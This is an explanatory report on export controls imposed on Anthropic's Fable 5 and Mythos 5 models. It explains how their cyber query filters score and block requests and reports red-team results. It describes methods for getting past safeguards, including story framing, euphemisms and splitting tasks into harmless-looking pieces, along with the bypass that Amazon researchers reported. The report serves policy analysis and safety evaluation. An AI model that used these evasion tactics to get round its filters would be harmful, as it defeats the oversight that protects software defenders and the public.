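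- It cannot simply block every subject that the two sets of rules cover. They extend across aerospace, advanced manufacturing and many other fields, so a model that refused to discuss them would be of little use to engineers and scientists.
- It cannot ignore the problem, because it may be legally responsible for every controlled answer it sends.

When the researchers wrote, neither the State Department nor BIS had issued authoritative guidance on these questions. The researchers want the government to concentrate on the most sensitive technologies and not demand perfect compliance.

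The trilemma is convincing if a company has to comply with all of export law at once, but it is weaker against a control on a few narrow categories. The company can refuse to give anyone detailed help with missile guidance, whatever their nationality and whether or not the details are already public, so its filter does not have to reproduce a lawyer's classification. Some students and licensed manufacturers would be refused help with legitimate work, but most users would never notice. This approach works best when a filter can recognise the category and little legitimate work falls inside it.

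Compliance is also easier inside the company, which knows its employees' nationalities. A foreign employee who gets a controlled answer from an unreleased model may have received a deemed export. Such models may lack the safeguards the company adds before release. Just Security recommends technology control plans, which universities and defence contractors already use. An AI laboratory's plan would include logging what employees ask its models, screening staff, training them in export law and carrying out regular audits.

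### How an earlier cyber control caught the defenders

Governments have already tried to control information about cyberattacks, and the results were poor at first. Some forty countries, including the United States, coordinate their control lists through the Wassenaar Arrangement. In 2013, they added controls relating to "intrusion software". The EAR define intrusion software as software designed to evade monitoring tools, such as antivirus programs, or to defeat a device's protective measures. The software must also extract or alter data, or make a program run instructions from outside. Many exploits, pieces of code that take advantage of a flaw in other software, fit this definition.

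The 2013 controls covered the systems that command and deliver intrusion software, and the technology for developing it. In May 2015 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2015) proposed requiring a licence to export these items anywhere except Canada.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) then received almost 300 comments, according to its *Information Security Controls* (2021). Many commenters wrote that the entries were too broad and did not accurately describe what the government wanted to control. Many also feared that the control on technology for developing intrusion software could cripple legitimate security research.

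Suppose a researcher in Texas finds a flaw in a German company's product. To get it fixed, the researcher has to explain to the company how an attacker could exploit it, and that explanation may also be enough for someone to write the exploit. Katie Moussouris, a security expert who helped renegotiate the controls for the United States, writes in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that the 2013 wording inadvertently covered reporting flaws and responding to attacks, and threatened defenders with "catastrophic delays".

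The US government dropped its proposal and went back to its Wassenaar partners in 2016 and 2017. In December 2017, they published narrower wording. It limited the hardware and software entries more specifically to "command and control" tools, excluded products that only deliver basic updates, and exempted technology exchanged for "vulnerability disclosure" or "cyber incident response". The Bureau of Industry and Security put the revised controls into a US rule in October 2021, eight years after the original decision. A second rule (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2022) took effect in May 2022.

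Akin Gump's *U.S. Department of Commerce Implements New Export Controls* notes that the new entries require a licence for every destination except Canada, unless an exception applies. The main exception, License Exception Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE), covers most destinations but not countries under the strictest US controls, such as Iran and Cuba. It also restricts exports to many other governments. Private recipients in countries such as China and Russia can receive items under ACE only in certain cases, for example if they are banks or hospitals, or need the items to respond to an attack. This restriction on private recipients does not apply to deemed exports, so a Chinese engineer working for a private company in San Francisco could receive information about intrusion software under ACE. The June directive barred the same engineer from using Fable 5 even to correct a line of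 code.

An exporter also loses the exception if it knows, or has reason to know, that someone will use the item to interfere with a computer system without the owner's permission. Under the EAR, the government can infer knowledge from a person's "willful avoidance of facts", so an AI company could not protect itself by declining to look at what its customers ask. If a filter has flagged a conversation as an attempted attack, the company would find it hard to deny that it had reason to know.

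BIS expected few licence applications. It counted 980 shipments in 2020 under the list entries that the rule changed, and found that 120 of them would need an application. The form takes about half an hour to complete. Nobody could apply for a licence for each answer from a model with hundreds of millions of users.

### The exploit is unlisted, but the explanation may not be

The control list generally does not cover attack code itself, which may be surprising given what officials feared in June. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *EAR 'cyber rule' FAQs* (2022) state that 4D004, the entry for cyberattack software, covers software designed to generate, command and control, or deliver exploits, but not the exploits themselves. If a program is itself intrusion software and also delivers other intrusion software, BIS treats it as intrusion software, so it is not on the list either.

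The technology entry, 4E001.c, works differently. It covers unpublished know-how for developing intrusion software, unless people are exchanging it to disclose a vulnerability or respond to an incident. If an American company sent each of the following answers to a foreign user, the current rules would treat them roughly like this:

| The model's answer | Treatment under current rules |
|---|---|
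| An explanation of an attack technique that is already on a public website | Not subject to the EAR |
| A finished exploit that a computer can run | EAR99, so usually no licence |
| A program that generates or delivers exploits and is not itself intrusion software | On the list (4D004), so a licence or an exception is needed |
| Unpublished know-how for writing an exploit | On the list (4E001.c), so a licence or an exception is needed |
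| The same know-how, sent to the people responsible for fixing the flaw | EAR99, so usually no licence |
| An exploit for military offensive use | Possibly a weapon under the ITAR |

So under the current list, a company could often send a user an exploit without a licence, but would need one to send an unpublished explanation of how to write exploits. This makes some sense for human exporters, because someone with the know-how can produce many exploits, while a single exploit may stop working once the flaw is fixed. It makes much less sense for a model, which can write a new exploit on request for a user who doesn't understand how exploits work.

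Code and know-how are also harder to separate in a model's output than on the list. The FAQ about exploits concerns "machine-executable" ones, but models usually write source code, which people can read, and often add comments explaining each step. BIS says elsewhere in the FAQs that technology may include source code. An exploit with detailed comments could therefore contain know-how that is on the list, even if the running program is not.

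Much of the information a model can give about hacking is already published in books and on websites, so the EAR does not cover it. But when a model finds a new flaw and works out how to exploit it, that information is unpublished. As models get better at finding flaws, more of their answers could come under the technology entry.

The exemption for defenders is also hard to apply because it depends on the user's purpose. Two people can send the same question about a flaw, one to repair a hospital's network and the other to break into it. A company reviewing only the text may have no way to tell them apart. An ordinary exporter can ask the customer for an explanation and check it, but an AI company cannot easily do this before each answer its chatbot gives.

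Little of this law would have applied to the bypass behind the June directive. Moussouris, who opposed the directive, read the research paper that described the bypass. According to Luta Security, Fable 5 refused to review flawed code for security problems but agreed to fix the code, and the researchers then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts for testing the fixes. Instructions for repairing ordinary software are hardly technology for developing intrusion software, and giving them to the people who maintain the code looks much like vulnerability disclosure. A test script that triggers the flaw might amount to an exploit, but a finished exploit is normally EAR99.

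The government described the bypass much more gravely. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said it enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon", Rozenshtein reported. Even so, a working exploit would be on the Commerce list only if it came with unpublished know-how or a delivery tool. If it were a military weapon, it could instead fall under the State Department's rules, which Lutnick does not administer.

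### An order about models, not outputs

Lutnick's letter named two models but did not specify any outputs. Rozenshtein thought the government was "clearly" trying to control specific categories of dangerous output, but he was relying on Anthropic's description of the order, because its wording did not become public until the following day.

If the control had applied to outputs, Anthropic could have argued that a particular answer was in a textbook, or that it was not required for any item on the list. Those arguments were irrelevant because the licence requirement covered the whole model. The exemption that security researchers had won in 2017 did not help them either, because they could not use the model at all.

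Commerce could at least have tried to write the narrower order, because an is-informed letter can cover an item that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) did not previously control. BIS also has a temporary classification, the 0Y521 series, for items it wants to control while it decides how to classify them permanently. Lutnick could therefore have required a licence for sending working exploits to foreign persons, even though exploits are not on the control list.

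The most plausible reason for not doing so is that Fable 5 would have stayed online, and Anthropic would have had to stop the exploits with the same filters that, according to officials, another company had just got past. Under strict liability, the government could have punished a failure only after the exploit had reached its user. This is a reason to distrust output controls, though Lutnick did not give it in his letter.

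## How does a query filter decide what to block?

A query filter scores each conversation for how dangerous it appears, and blocks it if the score is above a limit the company has set. On Fable 5, the filter works alongside several other safeguards. To see how they fit together, suppose a user pastes in the source code of a web server and asks for a program that exploits a flaw in it.

### From the request to the block

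Fable 5 splits the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and puts them through many layers of calculation. The intermediate results, called activations, tend to differ between a request for an exploit and a request for a recipe. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 describes a two-stage filter that uses this difference. First, a probe, which is a simple formula applied to the activations, screens all traffic. This takes very little extra computation because the model has to compute the activations anyway. If the probe flags a conversation, a separate language model trained as a classifier also examines it, and the system combines both results to decide whether to block.

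The checks cover everything the model reads, including files, web search results and stored memory, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*. A request to summarize a folder may therefore be blocked because of one document in it.

If the request passes, Fable 5 starts to answer. It may still refuse, because Anthropic also trains the model to decline dangerous requests, though an unusual prompt can sometimes get round that training, for instance by presenting the exploit as part of a story. The filter is a second line of defence because its decision does not depend on whether the model would have answered.

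The filter keeps checking as the model writes, since some requests look harmless until the model starts to answer. *Constitutional Classifiers++*, a paper by Anthropic researchers (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026), gives the example of a riddle about capturing "winter's breath" whose answer is a method for making hydrochloric acid. The filter can therefore block an answer before it starts or partway through. Anthropic's guide *Refusals and fallback* tells developers to discard any partial answer, though they may already have received it.

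Anthropic first published this method in January 2025. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) started with a "constitution", a list of written rules about which content to allow and which to restrict. They had a language model generate examples of both kinds, then varied the examples through translation, paraphrase and known bypass techniques. They used these to train one classifier to check requests and another to check answers. Attackers later exploited the separation between the two checks, for example by having the model call dangerous chemicals "food flavorings" so that the answer looked innocent by itself. In the 2026 version, Cunningham and colleagues therefore used a classifier that reads the request and answer together, and added the probe. Both papers dealt with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. For Fable 5, Anthropic applied the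 approach to cyberattacks and trained the classifiers mainly on long tasks in which the model works through many steps by itself.

### The hand-over to a weaker model

When the filter blocks a request in Anthropic's own apps, the request normally goes to Claude Opus 4.8, the company's next most capable model when Fable 5 came out, and the user sees a notice that the model has changed. Businesses that use the API receive only a refusal with a label such as "cyber", unless they have set up a hand-over themselves. Later versions work similarly. On Fable 5.2, Anthropic still sends cyber requests to Opus 4.8, but it sends biology requests to the newer Opus 5 and blocks some others outright, such as attempts to extract the model's hidden reasoning.

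Because of the hand-over, a programmer whose harmless request is blocked still gets an answer, often a good one. Anthropic can therefore block more requests than would be practical if it refused every one it blocked.

Opus 4.8 can evidently complete some of the high-risk requests that Fable 5 hands over to it, although it has its own safeguards and may block them again. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) goes too far in saying that Opus 4.8 lacks the reasoning capabilities to complete them. Anthropic tested the models on ExploitBench, which awards up to 16 points for progress towards a working exploit of flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. With safeguards off, Mythos 5 averaged 10.75 points and Opus 4.8 averaged 5.56. On another test, in which a model must reproduce known flaws from a short description, the scores were closer, at 83.8% and 78.1%. The hand-over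 is meant to remove the advantage that Fable 5 would give an attacker over a model already on the market.

### Reviewing conversations afterwards

An attacker can split a job into small requests that each look harmless, and a filter that checks one conversation at a time may miss the pattern. Anthropic therefore began keeping all conversations with Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for 30 days. It said it would use them to detect new bypasses and attacks spread over many requests, and to find harmless requests the filter had blocked by mistake. It promised not to train new models on them, to log every time an employee looked at them, and to delete them after 30 days in almost all cases.

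Many business customers had contracts under which Anthropic stored nothing. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* warned them that these contracts would not apply to traffic sent to either model, and that they could not opt out. In September 2026, after companies objected, Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. Anthropic still applies its standard policies to the Fable models, and is phasing in an option for customers to keep the monitoring data in cloud storage they control. The headline of Willing's (2026) article on the announcement, *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, was therefore premature.

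Keeping query records helps against an attacker who needs weeks, because the company can notice the pattern and close the account. It does little to stop a single dangerous answer, which the user has already received by the time anyone reviews it.

### Scores and thresholds

A classifier's score measures how strongly the text resembles the harmful examples it was trained on. In the system that Cunningham and colleagues tested on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the final score for a conversation that reached the second stage was:

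final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

These scores can be positive or negative, and a higher score means the conversation is more likely to be harmful. Suppose the probe gives a conversation a score of 2 and the classifier gives it −1. The final score is (0.55 × 2) + (0.45 × −1), or 0.65. The company chooses a threshold, and the system blocks conversations that score above it. The system would block this conversation at a threshold of 0.5 but answer it at a threshold of 1.

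Cunningham and colleagues average the probe's score over the most recent tokens so that one alarming word doesn't block a whole answer. They also set a low threshold for the first stage, because a false alarm there only sends the conversation to the second classifier. In a month-long trial on real traffic, the probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second classifier, and the whole system flagged 0.05%.

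A filter can make two kinds of mistake. A false positive is a harmless request that it blocks, and a false negative is a harmful one that it lets through. Suppose 100 out of 100,000 requests are harmful. With a high threshold, a filter might block 80 of the harmful requests and 100 harmless ones. If the company lowers the threshold, the filter might block 98 of the harmful requests, which cuts false negatives from 20 to 2, but it might also block 3,000 harmless ones. About 97% of the blocked requests would then be harmless, because harmless requests are so much more common.

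Moving the threshold reduces one kind of mistake but increases the other, because some harmless requests score as more dangerous than some harmful ones. A burglar and a security tester may even type the same words, and no threshold can separate identical texts. To reduce both kinds of mistake, the company needs a better classifier or more information about the user.

A company may choose the filter's threshold by first deciding how many false positives it can tolerate. In several tests, Cunningham and colleagues adjusted the threshold until the filter refused 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and then measured how many attacks got through.

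### The safety margin

Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests that it expects to be harmless, a band it calls the safety margin. Anthropic says that with this margin, "a request has to look very clearly safe" to get past the filter. The company made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch, accepting that this would frustrate users, so that it could make the model's other abilities widely available. At launch, the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, counting both correct and mistaken blocks.

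The margin also limits the damage from a bypass, because someone who gets slightly past the filter first reaches answers that Anthropic blocked only out of caution. Anthropic said the bypass behind the June directive reached only answers of this kind. The filter it trained in response also flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

Anthropic went further in biology and chemistry, where it had Fable 5 hand over most requests to Opus 4.8. A filter that broad comes close to banning both subjects, but only on Fable 5.

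Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, the version released in September, reports both a wider safety margin and fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch. These results seem contradictory, but a change of definition may partly explain them. In July, Anthropic used "false positives" to mean harmless requests that the filter blocks, but in September it used the term for blocked requests that the filter "is not intended to block". A harmless request inside the margin is a false positive under the first definition but arguably not under the second, since Anthropic intended to block it. Comparing error rates between models therefore requires knowing which definition the company used for each.

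### Fable 5's four categories of cyber requests

After Fable 5 returned in July, Anthropic published the categories that its cyber filter uses:

| Category | Examples | What the filter should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Writing ransomware; sabotaging a power or water system; stealing data | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Developing exploits; penetration testing, in which a tester attacks a system to check its defences; finding flaws that other widely available models cannot find | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to known legitimate users |
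| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems; finding flaws that other models or tools can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
| Benign use | Debugging; fixing known flaws; analysing how a piece of malware works | Allow |

"Dual use" here means useful to both attackers and defenders. Anthropic acknowledges that all security work is dual use to some extent, and that defenders regularly use some of the techniques it prohibits. It puts an activity in the first category if the activity helps attackers far more than defenders, is openly criminal, or could cause very great harm.

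According to Anthropic, whether a request in the second category is legitimate or harmful depends on who is doing the work and what authorisation they have. The filter can rarely verify either from the text of a request, so it should block the request to exploit the web server even if the user owns the server.

The boundary between the two dual-use categories depends on what other models can do. If a rival releases a model that can find a certain kind of flaw, a request to find such flaws may move from the high-risk category to the low-risk one, even if Fable 5 hasn't changed. Anthropic also moved the boundary with Fable 5.1, which lets all users search source code for flaws.

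### Where the safety categories and the law diverge

The filter estimates how dangerous a conversation looks. An output-category control based on current export law would instead depend on the user's nationality, whether the information has already been published, and whether the answer matches an entry on the control list. The filter checks none of these, so even if it never made a mistake by Anthropic's standards, it would let through some answers that need a licence and block others that do not.

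Suppose a student in Jakarta asks how an unpublished piece of malware hides from antivirus programs. Analysing malware counts as benign use, so the filter should allow a detailed answer. But that answer could contain unpublished know-how for developing intrusion software, which is on the control list. The exemption for responding to cyber incidents would not cover a student who was merely curious, so Anthropic would need a licence or an exception.

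A filter for cyberattacks also wouldn't be designed to block questions about manufacturing. An explanation of technique D from BIS's product X example is controlled, but it might look like any other engineering advice.

Cases where a filter blocks too much are easier to find. Fable 5's filter is likely to block a request for a finished exploit, although a company can usually send one abroad without a licence. It is also likely to block a penetration-testing exercise copied from a published textbook, which the EAR does not cover.

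Anthropic's test of whether other models can find a flaw and the legal test of whether information is published can give opposite results. If several models can find a flaw that nobody has yet written about, Anthropic treats finding it as low-risk, but the law still treats a new explanation of how to exploit it as unpublished.

The June directive named only Fable 5 and Mythos 5, so it did not cover answers from Opus 4.8 after the hand-over. A control on outputs would cover answers from any model, so Anthropic would be exporting controlled know-how if Opus 4.8 sent it to a foreign user.

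### What a filter for export law would need

An export-control filter would first need rules based on the control list. The method behind Constitutional Classifiers suits this fairly well, because it starts from written rules and Sharma and colleagues designed it so that developers could add new categories. A broad subject such as missile guidance would be easier to add than a numerical limit. To apply the limit for product X, the filter would have to work out whether an answer helps someone reach 400 MHz or only 399 MHz.

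The filter would also have to search before each answer to see whether the information had already been published. A match on a public website could show that it had, but finding nothing would not prove that it was unpublished, since it might be in a library book that no search engine covers.

To enforce export controls, a filter would need to know each recipient's nationality and location, and sometimes their employer and purpose. Filters can use information from outside the conversation. For its Opus 5 safeguards, Anthropic is "factoring in a range of account trust signals", and it runs a Cyber Verification Program through which people doing legitimate defensive work can apply for fewer restrictions on Opus models. Verified nationality could be another input, but the company would have to collect it from every user, including people who reach the model through another business's product.

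Finally, the filter would have to finish its check before the user received anything. Under export law, the company has exported whatever has appeared on a foreign user's screen, and even half an explanation can contain controlled technology. Stopping an answer partway may be enough for safety, because half an exploit may not run. To comply with export law, however, Anthropic would have to hold back each answer until it was complete, so users could no longer read along as the model wrote.

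However, Anthropic's categories fit the danger that officials described in June better than the control list, which mostly leaves out working exploits.

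## How reliable are query filters?

Fable 5's filters stopped almost every attack that used familiar methods, which suggests that a casual user would rarely get a dangerous answer. But British government specialists got partway past the filters within days. This result matters more for the case for a ban, because a foreign intelligence service can also hire specialists and give them time.

A bypass, or jailbreak, is a prompting method that gets past a model's safeguards. It is universal if it unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour, such as most kinds of cyberattack, and narrow if it unlocks one task or little more. While objecting to the June directive, Anthropic conceded that probably no AI company can currently prevent every bypass, and that someone would probably find a universal one eventually.

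### How long earlier filters held

Anthropic's researchers had published two evaluations of the method behind Fable 5's filters. For the first, in 2025, Sharma, Tong and colleagues had outsiders attack an early version for an estimated 3,000 hours. Nobody found a universal bypass that got the model to answer most of the test questions in as much detail as an unguarded model. That version blocked too many harmless requests to be practical, but a later one raised refusals on real traffic by only 0.38 percentage points. But when Anthropic invited the public to attack a guarded model in February 2025, one participant found a universal bypass. Failing to find one in thousands of hours is therefore only moderate evidence that none exists.

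In the 2026 evaluation, Cunningham and colleagues reported more than 1,700 hours of attacks on the newer system. No attack got it to answer all eight test questions in as much detail as an undefended model. Neither evaluation measured how well a filter stops cyberattacks.

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has compared safeguards across companies. Every system it tested remained vulnerable to some form of bypass, although safeguards were improving, according to the UK government's summary of the institute's first Frontier AI Trends Report. Computer Weekly reports that the time its testers needed to find a universal bypass rose from minutes to several hours over successive generations of models. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that in 2026 they found a universal bypass for the cyber safeguards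 of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI had supplied for the test.

### Attacks on Fable 5 before its release

On the evening of the June directive, Anthropic wrote that the US government, UK AISI, private organisations and its own staff had attacked Fable 5's safeguards for "thousands of hours in total" without finding a universal bypass. It did not say how many of those hours the US government contributed or what the government's testers found. Anthropic had given more detail about other tests in the system card it published at launch:

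| Tester | System attacked | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Fable 5 | A few hours, then about two more days | Answers to single questions about finding and exploiting flaws, then some multi-step attacks, but no reliable completion of long ones |
| Public bug bounty | Opus 4.8 with similar filters | About 100,000 attempts, or roughly 1,000 hours | Two narrow bypasses, none universal |
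| Private bug bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No bypass |
| Anthropic's automated attacker | Fable 5 | Up to 400 turns per run | 5% of short tasks completed |
| Trajectory Labs | Mostly Opus 4.8 with similar filters | Five days adapting one bypass, and about five more seeking a universal one | An exploit for Firefox and some simpler tasks, but no universal bypass |
| An unnamed partner | Fable 5 | 30 publicly known bypass techniques | No harmful answers to single requests |

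A bug bounty pays outsiders for the weaknesses they find. In its launch announcement, Anthropic said that its bounty had produced no universal bypass "in over 1,000 hours of testing". Those hours came from the public competition on Opus 4.8, not from attacks on Fable 5. In the competition, Opus 4.8 had the same second-stage classifier as Fable 5 but a different first-stage probe, because a probe has to be trained on the model it monitors.

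The bounty was also harder for attackers than real life in two ways. Participants had no API access, so they could not automate their attempts, and they could not rewind a conversation to just before a block and try something else. Anthropic itself listed both limitations.

UK AISI got dangerous answers to single requests within hours, while the unnamed partner got none, probably because their methods differed. The partner used techniques that were already public, which Anthropic could have trained its filters against, while UK AISI developed a new one. A filter that blocks every known technique may still be weak against someone who can invent another.

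The institute cautioned that its results were interim and that the time it took did not measure how Fable 5 compared with other models. Its testers spent some of those two days adapting their methods to long tasks in which the model takes many actions by itself. At the time of release, they were still changing the attack to make it work on complete tasks.

Anthropic's automated attacker could rewind and restart, so it better represents a patient adversary. It was a version of Opus 4.7 without the usual training to refuse, and it tried to get the target models to complete short offensive tasks, sometimes by splitting them into pieces. It succeeded on 73% of the tasks against Opus 4.7, 57% against Opus 4.8 and 5% against Fable 5. Anthropic does not consider the 5% a serious weakness, because some of the tasks were simple and also had legitimate uses.

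When nobody tried to evade them, the filters flagged 407 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, which measures progress towards a working browser exploit. But on average they did so only after 27 turns, and whatever the model wrote before then would have reached the user. Anthropic nevertheless reports that blocking kept Fable 5 from making any progress on the cyber tests it ran for the launch.

Anthropic expected the filters to withstand "several days of continuous attack by top red team experts", meaning people who attack a system to find its weaknesses. UK AISI's partial success after about two days does not clearly contradict that prediction, but it suggests that the margin was thin.

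### What a small error rate does to ten million requests

Besides missing attacks, filters can block harmless requests, which was the main complaint of Fable 5's critics. The launch figure of under 5% of sessions doesn't show how often this happened, because it includes correct blocks and counts sessions, each of which may contain dozens of requests. A security practitioner quoted by SecurityBrief UK was therefore wrong to call it "a roughly 5% false-positive rate".

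The same practitioner reported many more mistaken blocks in routine defensive work, where ordinary terms such as the standard labels for known flaws often set off the filter. Both observations can be correct. Most Fable 5 users never mention software flaws, so the share of all sessions that set off the filter can be low even if professional network defenders set it off often.

The filters also made the model harder to evaluate. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, some independent evaluators got refusals to flagged test questions, while others had to search the logs to find which answers came from Opus 4.8.

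Mistaken blocks add up quickly at the scale of a large AI company. As an illustration, suppose that one receives 10 million requests a day, of which 100 are harmful. Its filter catches 99% of the harmful requests and wrongly blocks 1% of the others:

- Of the 100 harmful requests, it blocks 99 and lets 1 through.
- Of the 9,999,900 harmless requests, it blocks about 100,000.

This filter blocks about a thousand harmless requests for each harmful one it stops, so a person reviewing blocked requests at random would read about a thousand, on average, before finding a real attack. Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.05% would reduce the mistaken blocks to about 5,000 a day, but one harmful request would still get through.

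The percentages don't measure how much harm an answer could do. Answering one harmful request a day may be tolerable if the answer describes an attack technique found in any library, but even one answer is too many if it contains a working exploit for software that runs power stations.

Retraining can greatly reduce mistaken blocks when the original filter was very broad, as Fable 5's biology filter was at launch. Anthropic later rewrote the filter's rules to describe harmless uses in more detail. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the new version cut biology hand-overs by about 85%. Anthropic said it had checked that the filter would "still generally trigger" on dangerous and dual-use research. It did not say how well the new filter resisted attempts to get round it, so the 85% figure does not show how much the change weakened security, if at all.

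### Why an average says little about a determined attacker

An average block rate treats every harmful request as a separate event, but an attacker who fails can try again. As a second illustration, suppose that each attempt to get past a filter has a 1% chance of working. The chance that at least one of 100 independent attempts works is

1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 0.63, or 63%.

If the company closes the attacker's account after five attempts, the chance falls to

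1 − 0.99^5 ≈ 0.05, or 5%.

The filter is the same in both cases. Someone who hears only that it "blocks 99% of attacks" cannot tell which of them applies.

Real attempts are not independent, which can help either the company or the attacker. A classifier gives the same text much the same score each time, so resending a blocked request usually achieves nothing, and a hundred near-copies are far less likely to produce a success than a hundred different approaches. But a skilled attacker learns from each block what the filter reacts to, which makes later attempts more likely to succeed. Once an attempt works, the attacker can reuse it or share it, and the chance of success per attempt may be close to 100% until the company notices.

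The public bounty shows that assuming a fixed chance of success per attempt is misleading. At 1% each, 100,000 attempts would have produced about 1,000 successes, but there were only two. Both came from people who had worked out adjustments for that particular task, while most attempts had almost no chance.

Closing an account stops an attacker only if they cannot easily open another. Twenty accounts with five attempts each allow 100 attempts, which brings the illustrative chance back to 63%. The company therefore has to recognise the same person behind a new email address and payment card, or ask for proof of identity that is hard to obtain twice. These checks may deter a casual criminal, but a foreign intelligence service can probably find twenty people with genuine passports to open the accounts.

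Anthropic said it aimed to make bypasses slow and difficult enough that it could detect them before anyone used them at scale. Under that approach, the filter's reliability depends partly on how quickly the company notices and closes gaps. In June, officials and Anthropic disagreed about a particular gap and about the company's speed in responding to it.

### The Amazon report

Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found the bypass that set off the June directive. Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, report that Amazon's researchers were testing Fable 5 shortly after the launch and promptly told Anthropic about it. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the bypass during a call with White House officials on another matter. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, which he did the same day. He also told Bessent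 that he was worried about the cyber abilities of every company's leading models.

The two sides describe the next day differently. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), an official said the administration spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. A source at Anthropic said the company was called at 1 p.m. and given 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", with no further details. Lutnick's letter followed about four hours later.

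David Sacks, who still advised the administration, gave its account on X that Saturday. He called the unnamed finder of the bypass a highly credible partner that both the government and Anthropic trusted (Fortune, 2026). He said the administration asked Amodei to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, and Amodei refused. He also said the government had imposed the control "reluctantly" and wanted to lift it once Anthropic had patched the problem (Tom's Hardware).

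Other officials also blamed the company's attitude. One accused Anthropic of "recklessness" (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the ban would never have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access instead of dismissing it as isolated. This is a stronger argument than the bypass alone, because the government has less reason to rely on a company's filters if the company won't fix gaps promptly, however good the filters were at launch.

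Anthropic argued that there was little to repair. On 12 June it said it had seen the technique used to find "a small number of previously known, minor vulnerabilities", and that other public models could find them without any bypass. In its fuller account on 30 June, Anthropic acknowledged that in one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. By then it had tested other models and found that Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, could find the same flaws. All eight models that Anthropic tried, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smallest, could produce the same exploit demonstration.

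The security expert Katie Moussouris largely supported this reading. She wrote for Luta Security that the researchers had used open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. She considered the requests that worked to be ordinary defensive ones and thought it was a mistake to call them a bypass. She told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line with what's actually in the research report".

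Moussouris sits on a Commerce Department technical advisory committee, so she was not obviously biased toward Anthropic. But the company had chosen her and given her the report, and she believed she was the only outside expert who had read it. Anthropic also made the comparison with weaker models itself. The officials quoted in these accounts described the danger but gave no technical details that anyone could check against that comparison.

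The evidence favours Anthropic on what the Amazon researchers obtained. If a small and much weaker model can write the same demonstration, an attacker gained nothing from Fable 5 in that instance. That does not show the technique was harmless, because the researchers tested it on known and planted flaws. They could check the answers, but they could not tell from such a test whether the same approach would have led Fable 5 to flaws that no other model could find. Officials were worried about what the model could do without the filter. One told Axios that the administration did not consider other companies' models a national security threat, because none surpassed the bar that Mythos had set.

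According to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*, the government's concern is that if people can easily get past Fable's safeguards, the model could pose foreseeable national security risks large enough that they might prompt intervention if another technology posed them. The Amazon report showed that people could get past the safeguards at one point, but not that they could reach anything uniquely dangerous there.

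### The retrained filter

Moussouris had warned that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour in the report, and that trying would only make the model worse at defence. Anthropic tried anyway. It says its new classifier blocks the technique "in over 99% of cases", and that in the remaining cases the model may give information too vague to help an attacker.

That figure applies to one technique. It does not mean that Fable 5 blocks 99% of cyberattacks, or 99% of attempts to get past its filters, and it would be wrong to use it as the catch rate in the example of 10 million requests. Developers can usually block an attack they have already seen by training on examples of it, but it is much harder to measure how well the filter will block new attacks.

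Moussouris was right about some of the drawbacks, since the new classifier also caused more false positives in routine coding. Programmers regularly find and fix flaws, so a filter that reacts to this work will interrupt many of them. The change made Fable 5 safer by the government's standard but less useful to the people who defend software.

Anthropic says researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's office for testing AI models, tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". This is the most favourable official verdict, but Anthropic is the only source for it. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* repeats the verdict, citing Anthropic, and mentions only the new safeguards.

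If Anthropic reported CAISI's assessment accurately, testers in Lutnick's own department thought highly of the old filters, which were running when he imposed the ban. That is awkward for him. But "extraordinarily strong" is a judgment without a number, and even the strongest filter available can fail against a team that has a month to attack it. Anthropic did not say how long CAISI tested the filters, on which tasks, or how often its testers got past them.

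### Tests after the models returned

In September Anthropic released Fable 5.1 along with a second round of results. Anthropic reports that the new filters flagged essentially every example in a collection of harmful cyber requests. The automated attacker did about as well against Fable 5.1 as against Fable 5. Anthropic had changed some of the tasks and the grading, so the September results are not directly comparable with the 5% from June.

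Trajectory Labs spent roughly 74 hours on Fable 5.1 and sent it more than 6,500 requests. It did not obtain a complete working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone in any task. It did report 11 possible bypasses, and Anthropic reviewed them:

- In one, the model had found a flaw and patched it, which Anthropic's rules by then allowed.
- In six, the testers had split the job into requests that each looked defensive or educational, but ended up with no working exploit.
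- In four, they had split the job in a similar way and did end up with one, with a weaker model supplying the critical steps.

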